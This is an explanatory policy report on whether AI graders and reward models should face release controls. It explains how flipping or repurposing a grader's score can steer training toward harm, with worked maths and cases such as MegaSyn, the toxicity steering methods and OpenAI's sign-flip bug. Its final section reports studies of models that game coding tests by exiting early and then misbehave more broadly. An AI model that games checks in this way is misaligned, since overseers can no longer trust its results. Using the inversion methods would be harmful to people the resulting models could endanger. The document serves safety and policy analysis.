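# Release controls for AI graders and reward models: the dual-use case and the lessons of DURC policy

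## What graders and reward models are, and why their release is in question

A grader is any automated system that scores or labels what an AI model produces. Developers use graders to train models, test them and monitor them after public release, and anyone can download many of the good ones for free. Most graders are meant to make models safer or more useful, but a score that steers training away from harm can steer it toward harm if the sign is changed. If that works well enough, there may be a case for limiting who can obtain some graders. US policy on "dual use research of concern" (DURC) has long required extra review of certain life sciences research because of a similar risk that other people could misapply the results.

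### Training by score

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

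Developers usually begin this further training, called post-training, by collecting good answers and training the model to predict them. Next, the model generates several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. This cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

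Training a model with a grader doesn't require anyone to write the ideal answer. The grader only has to pick out a better answer when the model produces one, so the method can teach qualities like tact that people struggle to specify in advance. It also means that the trained model drifts toward whatever the grader rewards, intended or not. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

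### Four kinds of grader

Developers train a *reward model* on comparisons or ratings. Usually, people or other models mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a whole answer into a single score. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released eight reward models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the series on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Most of the raw data was already public, in more than 40 collections on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. Human annotators checked a small part of it, and automatic methods built on their labels processed the rest.

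An *LLM judge* is an ordinary language model instructed to grade, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten items range from a hard rule (exactly five artefacts) to looser principles, such as using language that arouses curiosity. Rubrics often give each item a weight, positive for properties the developer wants and negative for unwanted ones (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

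The judge needs no special training. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small open model on scores from Gemini 3 Flash, an off-the-shelf Google model that graded answers against criteria written by experts. Fifty training steps cost about $12 in judge fees. The gain was modest (the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then slipped back), but the experiment shows that turning a written rubric into a working reward can be cheap.

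A *safety classifier* estimates whether a text is harmful or breaks a content policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a series of them. The version that reads whole texts was trained on about 1.19 million examples and labels a user's request or a model's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. The series covers 119 languages and is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use.

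Traditional safety classifiers learn a policy only from examples labelled under it. The version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole texts is given its developers' policy in its instructions, but they also trained it on examples labelled to fit that policy. Some developers now write the policy first and generate the examples from it, an approach that *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) extends to an open classifier for user requests. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that applies whatever policy its user supplies, so the user can change the policy without retraining the model. Such a classifier differs from an LLM judge mostly in its purpose.

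A *verifier* is a program that checks whether an output succeeds at a task. Lambert's example is a request for code that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the code, checks among other things that the tenth number is 55, and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. For mathematics, it can compare the final answer with the known one. Researchers often use the word more loosely. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) counts an LLM judge as a verifier, along with exact matching, a maths checker and code execution, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies the term to both reward models and judges. The narrow sense is more useful for questions of release, because a test program contains no learned judgement that anyone could extract or retrain.

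Graders and reward models are also used outside training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses the same verifiers to compute rewards during training and to measure correctness afterwards. A reward model can also rank a batch of finished answers so that the user sees only the best. One variant of Qwen3Guard reads a reply token by token, which lets an operator stop it partway. OpenAI runs an internal model related to its open classifier on the output of its image and video generators. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power.

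Graders can also be used before a model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list and a small classifier to remove text about biological threats from pretraining data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the missing knowledge. Limiting the release of graders would affect all of these uses, most of which are defensive.

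### What a release can contain

"Releasing a grader" can mean several things, because its parts can be released separately. One part is the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A model has open weights if the public can download them. In its 2024 report on widely available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists three consequences. Users can alter the model beyond what its developer intended. The developer can neither take the weights back nor see how people use them. Users can also run the model privately on their own machines.

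The freedom to alter a grader matters a good deal because a small amount of further training can invert its preferences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area also inverted its preferences in seven other areas. By comparison, the Skywork series took 26 million pairs to train.

A rubric, prompt or policy can be released without any model weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) released two collections of rubrics, one for medicine and one for science, that anyone can use with any judge. OpenAI did the opposite with gpt-oss-safeguard, publishing the weights and leaving the policy to the user. The model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, describes the models as "intended for safety use cases" and notes that the larger one fits on a single H100, a standard data-centre chip. The statement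 of intended use is effectively advice, since the licence lets anyone modify and deploy the models freely.

Labelled data is a third thing that developers can release or withhold, and it is sometimes the most sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and their trained language models but withheld the dataset of filtered pretraining text "in an abundance of caution". Presumably they saw that using a classifier to find dangerous material also produces a collection of that material. A related dataset, which they used to build the keyword list, is available only to people who register and apply.

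A developer can also keep everything private and offer only scores. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, takes text from customers and returns a classification. NTIA uses the term *structured access* for arrangements that give different people different levels of access at different times, such as weights for vetted researchers and nothing for the general public.

A paper usually describes the method whether or not the weights are released, so withholding the weights does not restrict access to the method. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests reward models, advises developers who want one for reinforcement learning to copy the recipe of a top scorer and adapt it to their own set-up, rather than use the released model as is.

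### Dual use, misuse and accident

Something is dual use, in the general sense, if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term long referred to goods with both civilian and military applications, and DURC policy gives it a much narrower legal definition. In AI, it has mostly referred to generative models. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reviews measures that researchers and officials had proposed to address harmful uses of such models, including export controls, restricted release and licence terms.

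A grader can be deliberately misused, or it can cause *accidental mis-steering*, in which the developer means well but the score leads to unwanted behaviour. The best-known form of accidental mis-steering is reward hacking, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defines as a model exploiting a flaw in the reward function to collect the reward without learning the behaviour that the function was meant to encourage.

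When the Qwen team trained a small model purely to satisfy Qwen3Guard, the share of prompts the model refused rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, since refusing is a reliable way to be safe. Many of those refusals were defensible, because the test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. Training with a second reward that also favoured helpfulness and penalised refusals brought the rate down to 5.3%. One outside grader still rated 98.1% of that model's answers safe. Another rated 86.5% of them safe, compared with 99.7% for the model that refused nearly everything.

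*Deliberate misuse* means using a grader to favour what its makers built it to penalise. Release controls are relevant to such misuse but do little about accidents, which happen to people who are entitled to use the grader. The controls could even make accidents worse, because fewer outsiders would be able to look for flaws.

Researchers who publish graders have tended to see no misuse problem. A checklist widely used at machine learning conferences includes a question about what safeguards authors have put in place for models or data with a high risk of misuse. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) answers that its models "have no such potential for misuse". *SPRM* (2026), which presents a reward model that scores the separate steps of a solution, marks the question as not applicable because it releases no new high-risk generative model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which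 studies small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, says that these probes cannot generate anything and that their main use is to reduce harm.

Three answers are a small sample, and the checklist makes such answers likely because its own examples of risky releases are language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The reasoning is still worth examining, because a grader that writes no malware or propaganda itself can help train a model that does.

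As far as the public record shows, governments also have no rules in force or published proposals that specifically target graders, though some general AI rules may cover them incidentally. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* discusses options for restricting model weights, including bans on wide distribution, export controls, licensing and staged release, but it addresses dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose systems. The case for controlling graders therefore has to be based on the characteristics of graders themselves.

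### Two tests for a release control

The case for limiting a grader's release depends on two tests, and the grader would have to meet both. The first is whether anyone can turn the grader toward harm in a way that adds to what models can already do. Reversing a classifier that flags hateful posts would make it favour them, but most language models without safety training can already write such posts. A grader that could tell a workable plan for a weapon from an unworkable one would be more useful for harm, because it would hold knowledge that the model in training lacks.

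The second test is whether the release adds anything to what people can already get. NTIA calls this *marginal risk*: the additional risk that open weights introduce compared with closed models and other technology. A new reward model for polite conversation adds very little when the Skywork series is already available, and a $12 judge may make many specialised graders redundant. But NTIA cautions that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

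It also concedes that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a release was dangerous may come only after the weights are public and nobody can recall them.

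## How a score steers training, and when it can be reversed

The first test for a release control is whether anyone can turn the grader toward harm. That depends on how a score changes a model during training. The mathematics shows that this reversal can take a single minus sign, and why the result is often useless to the person who tries it.

### From comparisons to scores

People struggle to mark answers consistently. In an early version of the labelling task for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10, and the ratings drifted as training went on. The team switched to asking which of four texts was best.

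A reward model has to turn choices like these into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a 50% chance. If A scores 2 points more than B, the chance is 88%.

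The reward model starts with poor guesses at the scores, and training adjusts its parameters until the formula fits the choices people made. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

A reward model's loss is 0.13 when it scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below, so it learns mostly from the pairs it gets wrong. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of the formula for four options. They trained a model using 5,000 choices about which text was most vividly descriptive, and labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

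Because the formula is symmetric, multiplying every score by −1 turns the probability of preferring A to B into the probability of preferring B to A. A sign-flipped reward model therefore fits a dataset with every label swapped exactly as well as the original model fits the real dataset. Someone who has the original model can get the opposite grader by flipping the sign, without collecting any reversed preference data.

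### From scores to a changed model

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting from where it began. Training looks for the model that maximises

average score − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's answers. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift.

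With no penalty, the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this failure distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It would happen even with a perfect score, and imperfect scores make it worse. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

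With the penalty, the best possible model has an exact form:

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If we call the right-hand side the target, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the trained model's divergence from the target. The first term is fixed and a divergence can't fall below zero, so the objective is highest when the trained model matches the target. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the score as evidence. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered what control theorists had worked out by 2007.

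Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with the starting probabilities and scores below, and β is 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | After training | After training on the reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | −2 | 0.003 | 0.66 |

In the ordinary case, multiplying 0.6 by exp(2), 0.3 by exp(0) and 0.1 by exp(−2) gives 4.43, 0.30 and 0.014. Dividing each by their total of 4.75 gives the fourth column. Reversing the scores swaps the first and last multipliers, which raises the probability of answer C from one in ten to two in three. Lowering the drift penalty β to 0.5 strengthens the effect, and the reversed scores then raise C's probability to 0.95.

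The reversed run does drift further, by 1.06 in the units of the formula compared with 0.30 for the ordinary run, because the model already favoured the answer that the grader scores higher. A model that starts out well behaved has to change more when it is trained towards bad behaviour.

A user can get a similar effect without training. In best-of-n sampling, the user draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With three samples, the user gets A unless all three are other answers, so the probability of A is 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94. If the user instead keeps the lowest-scoring of ten samples, the probability of C is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. These results are close to those of training, but the user has to generate extra answers every time.

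Real training only approaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many samples from the starting model and reweighting them. Their trained model was well short of it after 2 million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers have also dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. In those cases, the formula indicates the direction of change but gives little information about its size.

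### Three ways to redirect a grader

The simplest redirection is the sign flip in the table. It needs only the scores, so it can work through a paid service as well as on downloaded weights. OpenAI once did it by accident, as the next section describes.

A second way is to use a harm detector to select harmful answers. An operator normally discards the answers a safety classifier flags, but someone else can keep those and discard the rest. Korbak and colleagues describe the defensive version for a chatbot that must never curse. They multiply each text's starting probability by b, which should be 1 for clean text and 0 for text containing a curse. Their paper swaps the two values, obviously by mistake, so the printed formula describes a model that produces only text with curses. The mistake shows how small the difference is between the defensive and harmful uses.

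How well this works depends on how often the model already produces hazardous answers. Suppose a detector catches every hazardous answer and also flags 1% of harmless ones. If one answer in 10,000 is hazardous, about 99% of the flagged answers are false alarms. That matters little to a defender, who loses only 1% of the harmless answers, but it leaves a misuser with mostly harmless text. If one answer in 100 is hazardous, about half of the flagged answers are. If half of all answers are hazardous, the share among flagged answers rises to 99%, but this adds little because the model already readily produces them. Such a detector helps a misuser most in the middle of that range, when the model produces hazardous answers occasionally.

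The third way is to rewrite an LLM judge's rubric, which changes what the score measures but not its sign. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the operator supplies all the text the judge receives: the question, the correct answer, the model's response and an instruction to rate correctness from 1 to 5. A misuser could write a rubric that rewards harmful content along with clarity and accuracy, which a sign flip can't do. But the judge may refuse to grade against such a rubric, and it can't reliably reward a distinction it can't make.

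### Why a reversed quality score mostly yields bad text

Most reward models measure general quality, and an answer can be bad in far more ways than it can be good. A low-scoring answer may be garbled, rude, off the point or simply wrong. The formula for the optimum multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same score by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. Suppose one low-scoring answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the other 999 are merely poor. Flipping the sign of the reward can make the model give low-scoring answers nearly all the time, but still only one in 1,000 of those will be dangerous. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping a reward "would usually produce incoherent text".

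A hazard score puts hazardous answers alone at one end of the scale. Training a model towards that end makes only those answers more likely, to the extent that the grader is accurate. The drift penalty then helps the misuser by keeping the text as fluent as the starting model's.

The division between quality scores and hazard scores isn't clean, because the labelling instructions determine what gets the lowest quality scores. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the most positive and happy continuation, but also told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful. A rule like that concentrates such text at the lowest scores, so flipping the sign of the score can steer training toward it. A reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and safety comparisons is presumably somewhere between a quality score and a hazard score.

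Hazard scores also differ in what they detect. A classifier that has learned to recognise a dangerous topic or an alarming tone will, when its score is reversed, reward text with that topic or tone, whether or not the instructions in it would work. A grader that can tell working instructions from broken ones, such as a program that runs an attack on software and checks whether it succeeded, does not need to be reversed, because its ordinary score already rewards the harmful result.

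### Where the steering gives out

Because the optimum multiplies the starting probabilities, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. True zeros are rare in practice. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the last step of a language model gives every possible token some probability, and therefore every finite text. The practical limit is negligible probability, because an answer much rarer than one in n will seldom turn up in n samples, and training can't reward an answer that never appears.

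*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) states that for a rare answer to overtake a common one, the difference in their scores, divided by β, must exceed the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. In the worked example, C begins six times less likely than A. The logarithm of 6 is 1.8 and the score difference is 4, so C easily overtakes A under the reversed score. If C had started at a probability of one in a million, the threshold would be 13.3. With the same scores, C would not overtake A at β = 1, but would if β were below 0.3. Best-of-n sampling would need about 700,000 draws for an even chance of producing C once.

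Graders are also least reliable far from the data that trained them. A reward model learns from comparisons between the starting model's outputs, but the model being trained changes and begins to produce text unlike anything in those comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the model within the range where the score is valid. They also collected new comparisons during training. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting model 71% of the time over one whose reward model saw only early outputs. Reversing the score probably makes this problem worse. Developers want to know which of two good answers is better but have little reason to rank awful ones carefully, so the low end of the scale is likely to be the least accurate.

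The third limit is reward hacking, which gets worse as optimisation gets stronger, an effect researchers call *overoptimisation*. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

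The true score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the drift and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more data both improved the results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results of runs of up to 60,000. The drift penalty worked like stopping early. It halted the decline in the true score but did not raise the true score for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

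Random errors alone would not explain why the true score falls. If the grader's score were the true score plus well-behaved noise, the true score would rise more slowly than the grader's but would never drop. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train directly on the comparisons.

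Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that, with M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the permitted drift, whichever is smaller. In their tests, a reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the reference scores treated as true, and they trained other reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the square root of log M fitted the peak gains closely, but log M fitted almost as well. The trend also held when noise changed a third of the labels. The tests used best-of-n sampling and mathematical reweighting, without reinforcement learning or human judges.

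Such growth is very slow. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only 40%. If the rule holds for real graders, withholding a very large preference dataset would hamper a misuser less than its size suggests, provided the misuser can get a modest one. But even a modest dataset must exceed some minimum size, since Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

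LLM judges can fail more abruptly. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using a judge of the same size that could see the correct answers. Without any restraint, the model learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In similar runs, a smaller model added stray brackets and made-up formatting tags. A drift penalty brought the final accuracy to 55.5%. The researchers' own method reached 67.8% by steering training away from solutions where a tiny change in the model's parameters would change the score sharply.

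These errors also hinder misusers. Someone who optimises hard against a reversed hazard detector should expect text that triggers the detector without being hazardous. But both the problem and its remedies are public, and a misuser who can check the real result can also stop optimising early.

### Whether a verifier adds ability or draws it out

A verifier is harder to fool than a learned grader, so developers can train against it for much longer. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. If it adds new abilities, releasing a verifier for a dangerous task is more serious, because developers could use it to train a model to do something it couldn't do before.

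The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training against a verifier, in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then passed them. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read a starting model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

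Wu and colleagues found that, after training, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 problems that its starting model had never solved within the allowed attempts, but no longer solved 175 that the starting model had. The gains in reliability were still large. On a hard graph-colouring task, a closely related model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, although both it and its starting model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and reports that the starting model could solve all of them within 64 tries. Training another model for longer did bring modest gains in reasoning.

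Other experiments suggest the opposite. *KARL* (2026) trains agents to search for information and reports better results at every number of attempts, including on prompts that the agent had never solved before. In a controlled setting, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that the trained model reliably solved the hardest problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model could not practically solve them in full even with 1,024. However, those problems required shortcuts, and some shortcuts can be invalid steps that a check of the final answer misses.

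Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model ever succeeds during training. The most common algorithms make a group of attempts at each problem and reward each attempt according to how far it beats the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. They avoided this by first training the model on a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability, 20 in each of three rounds. Pass@256 then rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while training against the verifier alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

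*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses the same idea to predict whether a model will acquire a new behaviour. In its experiments, this depended on how many groups of attempts could be expected to contain a success, which a developer can estimate before training. A larger budget or repeated exposure to the same problems can raise that number. The experiments covered one kind of behaviour and one family of algorithms.

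Researchers agree less about combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models learned to chain known skills into longer sequences only if they had already seen some short chains. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with a 2025 result by Yuan and colleagues. According to *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Sun and colleagues found that models can learn even from problems they never solve at first, if the reward is fine-grained. A grader that gives partial credit may therefore teach things that a pass-or-fail verifier can't.

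The dispute is still open, and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from mathematics and coding. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicts to differences in how well the starting model suited the task. It is therefore risky to apply either side's conclusion to dangerous tasks, where models may start from a very different level.

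Even the finding that training only draws out existing ability is only partly reassuring, because a verifier can make rare successes usable. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts, say 256, is right. A person who asks a model for something dangerous and gets 255 failures and one success can't easily use the success without a verifier to identify it. A verifier lets them pick it out immediately and then train the model to produce it on the first try. If successes are too rare to find in any practical number of attempts, the verifier adds little by itself, and the misuser would also need worked examples or a grader that rewards partial progress.

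## Cases in which a grader steered toward harm

The documented cases include deliberate demonstrations by researchers worried about misuse and accidents in which a developer's own training run went wrong.

### A toxicity penalty turned into a reward

The best-known deliberate reversal of a grader involved one that scored molecules rather than text. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug discovery company in North Carolina, had built MegaSyn, a program that proposes new molecules, guided by machine learning models that score each one. In a passage reprinted in *Using Artificial Intelligence Drug Discovery to Design Chemical Weapons*, the developers explain that the program "normally penalizes predicted toxicity and rewards predicted target activity". Target activity means an effect on the part of the body's chemistry that a drug is supposed to change.

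The company had to prepare a talk on how people could misuse such software, for a conference run by the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. As a thought experiment, the team turned the toxicity penalty into a reward and ran the program. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the results in March 2022 as "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery". The run took under six hours (Tech Brew, *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find*, 2022) and produced a reported 40,000 candidate molecules (Suuberg, *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, 2022), none of which was synthesised.

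It is easy to read too much into the count, which covers molecules that the software's own models predicted to be dangerous. The program produced them at a rate of nearly two a second. It used the same score to guide the search and judge the results, so the count doesn't show how many molecules scored highly because of errors in the score. This is the overoptimisation problem again, and no laboratory test measured its extent. The experiment does show that the reversal took very little effort. Toxicity prediction is already a hazard score, so rewarding it instead of penalising it directed the search directly toward dangerous molecules.

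King's College London, Lentzos's university, called the paper a "wake-up call" for the field in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) disagrees, calling the paper an example of "trivial genius" because anyone who works on computational drug design already knows that software built to lower toxicity can raise it instead. The reply puts the chance of a real threat from such a molecule at "very, very low". A model that predicts effects from structure can't reliably predict whether anyone could make the compound at a reasonable cost, and many drug candidates with excellent predictions fail in later tests. A weapon also has to meet practical requirements that a toxicity score doesn't measure. States willing to break the law on chemical weapons already have effective ones, so they have little reason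 to look for more.

The two sides also disagree about what to do. Urbina and colleagues wrote that their company would restrict access to its models or offer them only through an API, a service that returns results without handing over the software. They also suggested a hotline for reporting misuse and more ethics training for science students. Von Csefalvay argues that these measures address a danger the paper never substantiated and would not stop a state or a well-funded group, and that the publicity could lead to rules that slow down harmless research.

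Much of this criticism depends on the narrow scope of a toxicity score. It would be weaker if the grader could also judge whether a proposal would work in practice.

### Text steering, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, language researchers published several methods that use a reversible grader to steer a trained language model as it writes, without retraining it. The grader is a second model, often called an attribute model, that estimates whether the text has some property, such as positive sentiment or toxicity, which in this literature means rude, hateful or threatening language.

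Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues released the first of these, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), in 2019. A small classifier reads the language model's internal activity as the model writes. Before each token, PPLM slightly changes that activity to raise the classifier's score. To make text less toxic, the operator has PPLM lower the toxicity score instead. The PPLM paper acknowledges that people could also use a detoxifying model to generate toxic language.

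GeDi, which Ben Krause and colleagues published in 2020, steers a language model with a smaller one trained to write in two modes, such as toxic and non-toxic. For each possible next token, the method compares the token's probabilities in the two modes and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the text is to belong to the desired mode. It then favours tokens that raise that estimate. The operator chooses the desired mode and can reverse the steering by choosing the other one.

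In DExperts (2021), Alisa Liu and colleagues trained an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each step the method adjusts the main model's score for every token:

adjusted score = main score + α × (expert's score − anti-expert's score)

These scores are log probabilities, up to a constant, so the adjustment multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. Suppose the expert gives an insult a 2% chance and the anti-expert gives it 8%. With α at 1, the insult becomes four times less likely relative to a neutral word. Swapping the two models makes it four times more likely. With α at 2, the factor is 16 in either direction. The researchers swapped the models in their sentiment experiments and steered text toward both positive and negative sentiment.

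All three papers tested only reducing toxicity, so they don't measure how well the reversal works. Releasing such tools still poses a problem, because both GeDi and DExperts contain a model that has learned to write toxic text. Anyone who downloads the complete detoxifier can use that model without reversing anything. The stakes were low because unfiltered language models already wrote abuse readily. More recently, researchers have shown that a judge's scores can also serve as the reward for deliberately removing a language model's safety training.

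### A flipped sign at OpenAI

The OpenAI accident happened while Ziegler and colleagues were training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a positive and happy tone. Someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The team was asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished. By then the model produced only sexually explicit text, "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was".

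The labelling rule against explicit text explains the subject matter. The fluency is more surprising, since a flipped reward alone would normally give gibberish. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) notes that the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. The account is brief, but the algebra suggests what happened. The team's code combined the score and the penalty as score − β × drift. Reversing that expression gives −score + β × drift, which rewards the model for drifting away from natural language and leads to gibberish. If the bug also reversed the sign in front of the penalty, the result is −score − β × drift. The model is then trained to get the lowest scores while staying close to ordinary English, which is what a deliberate misuser would want.

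This evidence is anecdotal, though first-hand. The researchers published no count of explicit outputs and no comparison with a correctly trained model. It is still a rare report of a complete reversal in a real training run. Nobody had designed the reward model to detect hazards, but one rule about offensive content in the labelling instructions was enough for the reversal to produce explicit outputs.

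OpenAI proposed a mechanism that would let any labeller halt training, modelled on the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. The labellers otherwise had no way to correct the run. If they were still rating new outputs, each low rating would have made the reward model better at recognising explicit text, and the reversed sign would then have pushed the language model harder towards producing it.

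The project also had a steering problem that no check of the code would have found. The team trained other models to summarise news articles, using labellers' choices between summaries. The labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The best-known version of the model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles, although the researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better. They suspected that labellers in a hurry were checking only whether a summary copied the text. The result was harmless, but the reward model had accurately learned the preferences of labellers who were using the wrong criterion.

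### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

Anthropic's November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examines a less direct way for a grader to cause harm. In its coding tasks, a program runs tests on the model's code and rewards the model if they pass. A model can fool some of these tests, for example by ending the program with a success code before the tests have checked anything, which the grader records as a pass.

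The researchers taught models about such cheats either in their instructions or through invented documents in an earlier stage of training. They then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training set-up. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, although the grader had never rewarded that other behaviour. This result is known as emergent misalignment.

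Outsiders couldn't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic keeps its training environments and model weights private. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved only about 5%, and they left three ways to cheat.

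In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most settings of the drift penalty. In the other, the instructions didn't mention the cheats, but the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. Both models from the Olmo family learned to cheat, but neither of the GPT-OSS models did.

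The table gives the misalignment rates, but for the version with instructions it includes only the runs that the researchers selected as the most misaligned.

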